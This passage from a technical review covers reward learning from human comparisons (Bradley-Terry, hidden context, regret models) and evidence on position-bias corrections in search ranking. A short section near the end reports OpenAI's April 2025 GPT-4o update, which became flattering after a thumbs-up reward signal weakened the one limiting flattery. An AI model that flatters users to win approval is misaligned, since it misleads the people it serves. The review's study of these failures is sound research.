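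A user's situation can also change during a conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study rewards that depend on a hidden state, such as what the user believes or wants. Two conversations can end with the same message even though one user understands the answer and the other is lost. A reward model that uses only the last message gives both the same reward. Zolnouri and Cayci estimate the hidden state from the conversation's history and prove a limit on the resulting error in the rewards. Collecting more comparisons reduces the part of that error that comes from having a finite number of them, but not the part that comes from a wrong model of how the hidden state changes.

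### Generalising to new text

Because overlap cannot be achieved for exact wording, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a prompt and answer affect the reward only through a limited set of underlying features, such as the prompt's topic and the answer's accuracy and length. If every combination of features can occur, choices between old answers can predict choices between new answers with the same features.

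The prompt's features matter even though both answers share them. They would cancel if they only added a constant to the reward, but the best length for a summary, for example, differs from the best length for a story. The reward model therefore has to learn how the features of the prompt and the answer interact, and it has to learn the features themselves from the text. If it misses a feature that matters, or learns one that only tends to appear with it, its predictions may fail when the two no longer appear together.

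Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, which scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one-quarter truthfulness plus three-quarters instruction-following and used it to simulate the choices. They varied how closely the two qualities were correlated in the training data. The table shows how often standard Bradley-Terry reward models correctly predicted the choice for new examples.

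| Correlation in training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

When good answers are usually good in both ways, a model can confuse the two qualities and still choose correctly most of the time. A developer who tested only on familiar data would see accuracy fall by 1.7 percentage points across the table and miss the fall of 6.7 points on shifted data. The risk is realistic, since the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. This is mainly a problem of estimation, because even the most correlated training set contained some answers that were better in one way than the other, and with enough of those a model could in principle learn the right weights.

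### When users' goals determine their prompts

The second experiment removes even that possibility. HH-RLHF is a dataset of comparisons in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The first group's prompts mostly asked for assistance, while the second group's tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added synthetic labels, which estimate how each pair would have been judged under the other goal. This let them vary the probability ρ that a prompt's type matches the annotator's goal. At ρ = 0.5 the prompt type and the goal are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the goal determines the prompt type, as in the original data.

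They trained three reward models. The base model received the goal as an extra input. The multihead model used a shared representation of the text with a separate output for each goal. The adversarial model was a multihead model with an added penalty if another network could guess the goal from the shared representation. This penalty discourages the model from relying on the prompt's type.

At ρ = 1, all three models predicted choices well for matching cases but were just under 55% accurate on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. The training data contained no helpfulness judgments on provocative prompts, so the models couldn't learn which choices came from the goal and which from the type of prompt. All three did better when the training data included some mismatched cases. The multihead model then beat the base model, and the adversarial penalty helped further, especially when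 mismatches were rare. A better architecture can therefore improve predictions when overlap is limited, but in this experiment it did not make up for a complete lack of overlap.

The models also had data on each annotator's goal, which developers rarely have. Ordinary users don't say whether they are judging an answer for accuracy, speed or entertainment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from past interactions. Inferring goals requires its own assumptions about how they affect behaviour.

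### When people disagree

Even if a company assigns prompts at random, one set of scores has to represent many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects choices but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

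The result follows from the training loss. Suppose the developer has unlimited data, samples all pairs equally often and allows each answer any score. Without regularisation, the loss is lowest when, for every answer A,

Σ P(A chosen over B) = Σ 1/(1 + exp(−[score of A − score of B]))

where both sums run over the other answers B. The left side is A's Borda count multiplied by a constant. The right side rises with A's score, so the answer with the highest Borda count gets the highest score, and likewise down the ranking.

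Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count. The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. With only A and B in the dataset, A would score higher. If the Bradley-Terry model were true of the population, the choice of pairs wouldn't matter given enough data. As with two-tower models of clicks, the selection affects the result because the model is wrong.

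Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If the 60 people who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, and A would win.

Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and annoys the others, for whom it is worth −1 point. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so a chatbot meant to maximise average benefit should mention it. If it were worth only 2 points to low-income users, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, 20% of users choose the answer with the information and 80% choose the other.

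Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use such comparisons to recover the ranking of answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. In their proof, each person reliably chooses whichever answer benefits them more. If people instead chose more consistently when they cared more, their consistency would give some information about how strong their preferences were. But an analyst would have to assume that consistency reflects strength of preference rather than, say, how easy the answers are to tell apart.

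Bradley-Terry training does rank answers by average benefit if hidden differences between people add independent variation, with the same well-behaved distribution, to every answer's value. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because, for some people, the information matters far more than the alternative.

### What a split vote means

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden affects the choices. They tested one version on HH-RLHF without giving it the annotators' goals. The text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

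They also measured the practical effect using pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. Scoring answers by the pessimistic end of an estimated distribution reduced the latter figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

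However, these distributions depend on an assumed form. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between people. M-estimators are a broad class of methods that minimise an average loss over the data, including maximum likelihood.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show what remains unknown when people make anonymous forced choices. Suppose answers A and B each get half of the votes. At least three situations would explain this:

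| | Everyone wavers | Two opposing camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same person disagrees with an earlier choice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Would choose "no preference" if possible | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The right response differs in each case. A developer might average out the wavering, personalise answers for the two camps, or ignore the comparison if people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall balance of opinion. Asking some people twice would reveal how much of the disagreement is lasting, and allowing "no preference" as an answer would reveal ties. The first test assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their tastes. If people remember their first choice and repeat it, wavering would look like lasting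 disagreement.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Bradley-Terry also leaves open what the reward stands for. In robotics and games, researchers often ask people to compare short segments of behaviour and assume people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a segment leads. They illustrate this with two clips of a car, one speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit and one escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

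Their alternative is based on regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results,

Regret = best total achievable from the start − (rewards during the segment + best total achievable from the end)

To compare the two models, they taught people a game about a delivery van, with rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these choices better, with a test loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could test the choice model separately. A developer trying to discover the rewards can't do this as directly.

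The difference could matter for chatbots in longer conversations. Suppose a user makes a vague request. Guessing what they mean is worth 2 points now and leaves 1 more to gain, while asking a clarifying question is worth nothing now but leads to an answer worth 5. The guess is 2 points better by partial return. But its regret is 5 − 3 = 2 and the question's is 0, so the question is 2 points better by regret. If an annotator judges by regret and the developer treats the choice as a report of immediate reward, the estimated difference has the wrong sign. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this kind of misreading. The two models give the same result for two answers to the same prompt that both end the conversation.

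Knox and colleagues also prove that, given every possible comparison, choices based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, whereas choices based on partial return may not. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but the van would now earn points by never arriving. Similarly, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of answers to one prompt, but it could encourage a chatbot to prolong conversations if a developer adds up rewards over many turns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change people's choices to fit the model instead of the reverse.

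### Preferences and mistakes

Regret and partial return both assume that people tend to choose what they value. Without some such assumption, we cannot infer anything about preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns rewards into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

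For example, suppose 70% of annotators choose a confident but false answer over a hesitant but true one.

| What annotators value | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Confidence | They usually pick the answer they value more |
| Truth | They mistake confidence for a sign of truth |
| Hesitancy | They usually pick the answer they value less |

All three accounts can predict the same 70%. The last can fit the Bradley-Terry formula too, because every probability stays the same if we reverse the sign of every reward and assume that people favour lower rewards.

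Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last account, absurd as it seems. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. Some empty accounts are simpler still, such as one in which the person values nothing and acts by fixed rules. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that any sensible account of human values is much more complicated than the empty ones, and support this with evidence about the variety of human biases.

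A "normative assumption" about what people value or which choices count as mistakes would help, but more data wouldn't, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A developer could give annotators more time and a way to check facts. If they then switched to the true answer, most of us would sensibly conclude that they had valued truth all along, but that conclusion assumes that informed choices reflect people's values better than hasty ones. An analyst unwilling to make such assumptions could report all the rewards that fit the data.

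### What comparisons can refute

Parts of the Bradley-Terry model are still testable. With only two answers to a prompt, the model can match any choice frequency between 0 and 1, so it can't be tested unless the developer restricts how rewards relate across prompts. With three answers, it can be. If A beats B by odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then under the model A must beat C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

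Cycles are the clearest violation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three people each have consistent preferences, but their majority preferences form a cycle. This occurs if one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. By symmetry, Bradley-Terry training would give all three answers the same score and predict that each answer in a pair is preferred 50% of the time.

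Less dramatic violations can also rule out single scores. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the higher of the two. Any model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to one score per item satisfies this condition, so a violation is evidence against all such models, not just Bradley-Terry. They asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and rejected the single-score account for nearly every combination of model and task. Controlling for the wording of the question and the order of the options didn't remove the violations. Mixtures of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better.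 These results are relevant to reward models because developers also use language models as annotators.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the odds rule on 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They expected the rule to fail for closely related models. Such models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a small advantage may decide the vote more reliably than it would between very different models. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that weren't ties, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

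The effect was larger for more closely related models. Compared with votes between unrelated models, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted 70% chance of winning becomes 76%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the Bradley-Terry scores were more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often one beats another.

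Bakshi and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the same error occurs in reward models, which score individual answers to a given prompt. The concern is still plausible because training sets often mix pairs of answers from one language model with pairs from different models. Their test also needed outside information about which models were related. If every pair could have its own multiplier, it would be impossible to separate the multipliers from the scores using the votes alone.

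*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) provides a formal test of that model, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) provides one for a wider family of choice models. These tests need data that link the items through enough comparisons. Many preference datasets contain just two answers per prompt and one person's choice between them, so they have no cycles and no repeated votes for calculating odds.

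Even a perfect fit would not resolve the deeper ambiguities, such as whether people disagree because they choose at random or because their tastes differ. Suppose everyone has fixed tastes and never chooses at random, but the value of each answer varies independently between people according to a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The population's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A developer seeing this fit might treat the minority's votes as noise, even though they all reflect settled preferences.

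## How have unbiased methods done on real user data?

Most tests of methods for correcting bias in clicks use simulated users, who behave exactly as the researchers assume. Results with real users are mixed. On the largest public log of web searches, corrections for position bias have barely improved rankings and have sometimes made them worse. They have done better in live tests and on ratings of randomly chosen items. These tests measure success in different ways, so a method can fail one of them even if its assumptions are right.

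### The Baidu dataset

In 2022, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu released a random sample of 1.2 billion search sessions, described in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2022). For each search, the log records the query, the results (usually ten), their positions and what the user did. Separately, experts rated about 400,000 results for 7,008 queries on a scale from 0 ("bad") to 4 ("perfect"). Researchers can therefore train a ranking model on clicks and check it against the experts' ratings.

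The usual score for this is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which rewards a model for putting good results near the top. If Gᵢ is the weight given to the label of the result in position i, then

DCG@10 = Σ Gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where the sum runs over the first ten positions. The divisor is 1 for first place, 1.585 for second and 2 for third. Suppose three results have labels of 3, 2 and 0, and the weights equal the labels. The best order scores 3 + 2/1.585 + 0 = 4.26, and the reverse order scores 0 + 2/1.585 + 3/2 = 2.76. Some studies divide by the best possible score to get normalised DCG (nDCG), which is 1 for the best order here and 0.65 for the reverse.

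Zou and colleagues trained a language model to rank results, once without correction and once with each of four corrections for position bias. The table gives the DCG@10 of each version.

| Method | All queries | Frequent queries | Rare queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.170 | 8.812 | 3.942 |
| IPS | 6.194 | 8.969 | 3.925 |
| Regression-EM | 6.177 | 8.904 | 3.927 |
| Pairwise debiasing | 6.214 | 8.924 | 3.961 |
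| Dual learning algorithm | 6.236 | 9.147 | 3.920 |

Ai and colleagues' dual learning algorithm estimates relevance and examination together. Hu and colleagues' pairwise debiasing method has a proof, but as explained earlier, it holds only when there is no bias to correct.

Over all queries, the best correction improved the score by about 1%, which is less than the uncorrected model's variation between runs (about 0.12). The only larger gain was 0.34, from the dual learning algorithm on frequent queries. Zou and colleagues suggest that clicks on a good search engine may not have the simple, strong bias that the methods assume, so they may overcorrect.

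### A second look at the data

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) found serious problems with this experiment. Randomly ordering the search results in the test set gave a DCG@10 of about 6.69, higher than any of the five trained models. The IPS model used position-bias values built into a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks. More than a fifth of the results in the log were placeholders, such as a box showing what other people had searched for. Most of the methods also scored each result separately, although ranking models often do better when training compares the results in a list.

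Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and estimated position bias from the log by comparing the click rates of pages that had appeared in different positions for the same query. They then trained small ranking networks on 1.8 million sessions, tuned the settings for each method and averaged the results over five runs. The networks' main inputs were numerical summaries of each query and page from a language model they had trained. They also trained six language models from scratch, one for each method, to see whether corrections helped more when applied while training the language model.

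In the table, "pointwise" training scores each result separately, and "listwise" training compares all the results in a list. LambdaRank compares pairs of results and gives more weight to the pairs that most affect the ranking score.

| Training | Correction | Small network, DCG@10 | Language model, DCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 7.546 | 7.251 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower | 7.639 | 7.456 |
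| Pointwise | Regression-EM | 7.657 | – |
| Pointwise | IPS | 7.436 | 6.296 |
| Listwise | None | 7.844 | 8.478 |
| Listwise | IPS | 7.885 | 7.450 |
| Listwise | Dual learning algorithm | 7.890 | 7.802 |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.233 | – |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 | – |

In the small networks, no correction for position bias changed the score by more than 0.11 in either direction, while switching the loss function from pointwise to LambdaRank raised it by 0.69.

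The corrections had larger effects on the language models, but most were harmful. The uncorrected listwise model scored best, at 8.478. Adding IPS reduced its score to 7.450, and the dual learning algorithm reduced it to 7.802. Only the two-tower correction helped. Hager and colleagues trained one language model per method, with default settings, so some of these differences may be luck. They say researchers don't yet understand how the corrections interact with this kind of training.

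The corrections did improve click prediction. Hager and colleagues measured this with the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what users did. For the small pointwise networks, it fell from 0.221 without correction to 0.213 with the two-tower model. This is good evidence that position affects clicks on Baidu, but weak evidence that the model estimates relevance correctly. Unlike the uncorrected model, the two-tower model uses each result's position to predict clicks, so it would have an advantage even if its relevance scores were no better.

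All of these models also did worse than BM25, a much simpler formula from the 1990s that measures how well a page's words match the query. BM25 scored 9.544 without learning anything from clicks. Some of the small networks had BM25 scores among their inputs and still ranked pages worse than BM25 alone after training on clicks.

### Why did the corrections fail?

Hager and colleagues discuss six possible explanations. Some would mean that the causal assumptions are wrong, and others that the experts' labels are the wrong way to test those assumptions.

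| Explanation | What would be at fault |
|---|---|
| Position has little effect on clicks | The assumption that there is a large bias to correct |
| Users behave in more complex ways | The user model |
| The log can't separate position from relevance | Identification |
| Baidu's search engine is already very good | The user model, with the logging policy making its errors worse |
| The test queries and pages differ from those in the log | The match between the log and the yardstick |
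| Users and experts want different things | The yardstick |

The first explanation is unlikely because three methods that compare the same page in different positions all found a strong position bias, as did Regression-EM, which compares similar pages. Their agreement also makes non-identification less likely, since the methods could have produced different answers if the log were ambiguous.

But agreement between methods that share a user model can't show that the model is right. Baidu didn't move the pages at random. Hager and colleagues suspect that it used extra information about the context. If Baidu placed a page higher for users who were more likely to want it, part of the apparent effect of position is really the effect of relevance, and all four estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

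Several later studies have tried richer user models on Baidu's clicks. *Contextual Dual Learning Algorithm with Listwise Distillation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 paper by much of the same team both trained models on about 485,000 sessions. The 2025 paper introduced the query-level correction described earlier. The table compares the models' nDCG@10.

| Method | Yu and colleagues, 2024 | Yu and colleagues, 2025 |
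|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.4967 | 0.4948 |
| IPS | 0.4675 | 0.4925 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.4975 | 0.4952 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 0.4998 | 0.4983 |
| Examination depends on other clicks | 0.5024 | 0.5002 |
| The paper's own method | 0.5025 | 0.5020 |

Methods that consider only position again did no better, or barely better, than the uncorrected model. Those that also consider the rest of the list did slightly better, and the 2025 paper found its gain statistically significant. The position-based model therefore seems to leave out a real effect. But the gains are small. The largest in the table is 0.007, while the score for IPS differs by 0.025 between the two papers.

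The 2025 paper also describes behaviour that the position-based model misses. Yu and colleagues trained separate models on sessions with a single click, grouped by the position of the click. The models trained on clicks in first and fourth place produced better rankings than those trained on clicks in second and third, even though far fewer sessions had a click in fourth place. They attribute this to phone screens, which typically fit three results. Someone who scrolls to the fourth has probably rejected the first three, whereas someone who clicks the second may have been happy with the first as well. In the position-based model, a click on one result gives no information about why the user skipped another.

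Mistaken assumptions about skipped results can hurt a method's performance. One method in the same comparison assumes that an unclicked result is more likely to be irrelevant if the user probably looked at it. But good search engines put relevant results at the top, and users often click only one of them. The method scored 0.4085, far below the uncorrected model's 0.4948.

Better rankings also don't show that a method has estimated examination correctly. The 2024 method estimated that users look at tenth place 89% as often as first place, while the estimates from backdoor adjustment fell about as steeply down the page as the raw click rates. Despite this large difference, the two methods' nDCG scores differ by less than 0.003.

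Two other projects suggest that there is more to gain from modelling the whole list. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) built *CLAX*, software that can train ten classic click models quickly enough to use the entire Baidu log. Some of these models assume that users read from the top and stop once satisfied. The paper reports that such models can rank results better than the widely used two-tower model. *RewardRank* (2025) trains a network to predict whether a list as a whole will get a click, then trains a ranker to produce lists that score well. It reports better results than earlier methods on Baidu's real clicks, although it openly gives up unbiasedness for stability.

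If a search engine puts the most relevant results first, a two-tower model that misdescribes user behavior may credit position with some of the effect of relevance, as Hager and colleagues later found. De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, looked for signs of this problem in Baidu's data. They first trained a model to imitate Baidu's ranking from the features of each query and page. The model reproduced the logged order well (nDCG@10 of 0.933, compared with 0.705 for a random order), so position and page features are closely related in the log.

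They then tried two remedies proposed by other researchers. One randomly switches off the position part of the two-tower model during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on position. The other is Luo and colleagues' backdoor adjustment.

| Method | DCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.67 |
| Imitation of Baidu's ranking | 7.33 |
| No correction | 7.46 |
| Two-tower | 7.62 |
| Two-tower, position randomly switched off | 7.49 |
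| Two-tower, backdoor adjustment | 7.43 |
| Trained on experts' labels | 10.95 |

Both remedies made the two-tower model worse. The ordinary two-tower model also was not particularly weak on queries that the imitation ranked well, where the confusion between position and relevance should be greatest. These results are evidence against the explanation, but they are not conclusive, because the imitation may differ from Baidu's real system, and Yu and colleagues found small gains from backdoor adjustment in both of their papers when they combined it with the dual learning algorithm.

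**Unfamiliar queries and pages.** The model trained to imitate Baidu's ranking scored slightly worse than the click-trained models and, like them, far worse than the model trained on experts' labels. A wrong user model can't explain its low score, because it learned from the order of the results without using clicks or a user model.

Both kinds of model learned only from results that Baidu had shown, usually the top ten. The experts also rated pages from much further down the list of candidates, as far as 990th place, and they rated more than half of all the results as bad. If the ten results for a query all match its words, they give a model little evidence that matching words matter. This could explain why BM25 did so well on the experts' test. The queries also differ, since only about 13% of the experts' queries appear in the training log, and these make up less than 0.1% of it.

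Another experiment supports this explanation. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant pages to the training data of a ranker that learned from clicks on Sogou, another Chinese search engine. The ranker became better at separating relevant pages from irrelevant ones and at ordering the relevant ones. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because they had only ten hand-checked irrelevant pages for testing.

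Such a mismatch wouldn't refute the unbiasedness theorems, because they don't cover pages that never appear in the log. Those pages have no chance of a click, so overlap fails for them. In principle, a corrected model could estimate relevance perfectly for the logged results and still do badly on the experts' test. Unlike most of the user model, the mismatch is easy to check, because the dataset's creators know which pages they included in each part.

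The last explanation is that the models learned what users want and the experts wanted something else. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their guidelines generally favour up-to-date pages over authoritative ones, but they note that people with medical questions may care more about authority. Experts also have to guess what a query means. Joachims and colleagues point out that experts have to average over everyone who might type the same words when they label a page, while the person who clicks knows what they were looking for.

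The experiments with Sogou and a private set of Baidu searches give some indication of how much this matters. Yu and colleagues asked a language model to rate results using the experts' guidelines, then compared rankers trained on those ratings with rankers trained on corrected clicks. They scored both against human experts. On Baidu, the nDCG@10 was:

| Training data | Frequent queries | Medium | Rare queries |
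|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Language model's ratings | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.621 |

Clicks won on frequent queries. If the only problem were that users and experts disagree, clicks should have lost there too, especially as the language model had the experts' own instructions. Yu and colleagues suggest that search engines find many relevant pages for frequent queries, so the remaining differences are in quality and authority, which clicks reflect better. Rare queries may have too few clicks to learn from. Disagreement may therefore explain part of the result, but the shortage of data on rare queries probably matters too.

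Position corrections had disappointing results on the Sogou data as well as on Baidu's public dataset. The uncorrected model had an nDCG@10 of 0.867, and five corrections scored between 0.865 and 0.868. One of them, backdoor adjustment, did better at choosing the top result, with an nDCG@1 of 0.725 compared with 0.699.

The evidence suggests that the methods fail both because their user model is too simple and because the test uses pages the log doesn't cover, but it can't show how much each contributes. Hager and colleagues call for a dataset with clicks and expert labels for the same queries, which would at least remove the differences between the training and test queries. They also recommend testing the methods on their intended tasks, such as estimating position bias or increasing clicks.

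### Ratings of randomly chosen items

Recommender-system researchers have test data that fit the theorems better. In two public datasets, people rated some items they had chosen themselves and others that the researchers had picked at random. Researchers can train a model on the first set of ratings and test it on the second. Because the test items were picked at random, the model's average error on them estimates its error over all items without needing any weighting.

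Schnabel and colleagues used the Yahoo! R3 and Coat datasets in their 2016 paper on recommender systems. Yahoo! R3 contains song ratings. For Coat, 290 online workers each rated 24 coats they chose themselves and 16 chosen at random. The table gives the mean squared error on the randomly chosen items.

| Dataset | No correction | IPS | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 1.89 | 0.99 | 48% |
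| Coat | 1.20 | 1.09 | 9% |

These are real improvements on real ratings, but the large gain on Yahoo! R3 depended on some of the random data. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities, using the formula

P(user rates the item, given a rating of r) = P(rating is r, given that the user rates the item) × P(user rates the item) / P(rating is r)

The first two quantities on the right come from the self-chosen ratings. The last is the share of all items, rated or not, that would get a rating of r, and it can only come from the random sample.

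In the earlier example with worlds A and B, 28% of users rate an answer and 43% of those ratings are positive. Suppose a random survey finds that 60% of all users are satisfied. The probability that a satisfied user leaves a rating is then 0.43 × 0.28 / 0.6 = 0.2, as in world B. IPS divides the 120 positive ratings by 0.2 and correctly estimates 600 satisfied users. With the survey, IPS no longer needs the untestable assumption that rating doesn't depend on satisfaction.

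For Coat, the researchers instead estimated propensities from recorded features of the workers and the coats, which does require the untestable assumption. The gain was much smaller, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to show that the assumption was the reason. The larger gain on Yahoo! R3 is evidence for IPS combined with a small random sample, and doesn't justify expecting the same from IPS alone.

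### Live tests

A live test measures how real users respond to a new ranking. The training clicks and the evaluation both come from users of the same product, which avoids the mismatch between an old log and a separate set of queries judged by experts.

Joachims and colleagues tested inverse propensity scoring (IPS) on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the one at a random position among the first 21, and used the change in the top result's click rate to estimate how often users look at each position. They then trained two rankers, one with IPS and one without, on about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of normal use.

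They compared rankers by interleaving, which mixes two rankers' results into a single list and records which ranker's results get more clicks. Because both rankers' results appear throughout the list, position bias affects them about equally, and the comparison doesn't require estimating that bias.

| IPS ranker compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
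| The uncorrected ranker | 95 | 60 | 102 |

If the corrected and uncorrected rankers were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The correction therefore helped, even with a simple model of position bias and relatively few clicks.

The design had two advantages over most of the work on Baidu's data. Random swaps kept relevance from distorting the estimated effect of position, and users rather than experts judged the outcome. The hand-tuned ranker was probably also easier to beat than a search engine like Baidu's.

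But the result doesn't prove that the user model was correct. Joachims and colleagues smoothed their estimates by mixing them with raw click rates, so the propensities they used weren't purely experimental. Their simulations suggest why a rough model can still help. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, while underestimating them could be damaging. Training without correction amounts to assuming that users look at every position equally, which is an extreme overestimate for the lower positions, so even an inaccurate model of position bias can be closer to the truth.

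Companies have also reported gains with live users. *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (Wang, Bendersky and colleagues at Google, 2016) studied searches through people's own files and messages. Training on clicks leaves out searches that got no clicks, so the researchers weighted the remaining searches to compensate. Live experiments showed significant improvements. To estimate the weights, they showed some users results in random order, which Joachims and colleagues criticise because it makes those users' results worse.

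Live tests can also compare corrections. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), Zhao, Hong and colleagues tested three ways of handling position bias on YouTube. Adding a small separate network for position, similar to a two-tower model, raised an engagement metric by 0.24%. Discouraging the model from relying on position raised it by 0.01%, and giving the model the position as an extra input lowered it by 0.07%. Companies choose which tests to publish and rarely report failures like these, so published results probably make corrections look more reliable than they are.

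Some evidence from industry comes from logged clicks instead of live tests. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added trust bias to the user model and reported significant gains over earlier corrections on three sets of personal search data. Outside experts can't label people's private messages, so clicks are the natural way to evaluate rankings. But position and trust bias also affect the test clicks. If researchers correct them with the same user model as the training clicks, an error in the model can affect both the ranker and its score. Unbiasedness also can't explain the method's gains, since Vardasbi and colleagues' proof rules it out.

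A win in a live test shows that users clicked or watched more, which may not be what the developer ultimately wants. In interleaving, a ranker that favours catchy titles could beat one that favours useful articles. Experts could catch this, but their labels have the weaknesses described above.

### When users prefer the wrong answer

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, did well with users in a live test, but the company later had to withdraw it. According to OpenAI, a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

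Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery that could confirm their concern. It chose to rely on the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

This case concerns what the ratings measure more than who leaves them, since users who never press a button may enjoy flattery as much as those who do. It doesn't test any theorem about unbiased estimation. OpenAI's account mentions neither propensities nor any attempt to correct for which users leave ratings, and it describes several changes made together, so the effect of the thumbs data alone is unknown.

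## What can be concluded without the untestable assumptions?

An analyst who can't defend an assumption can drop it and report every value that the data still allow. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a quantity as partially identified if the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one.

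### Bounds from missing ratings

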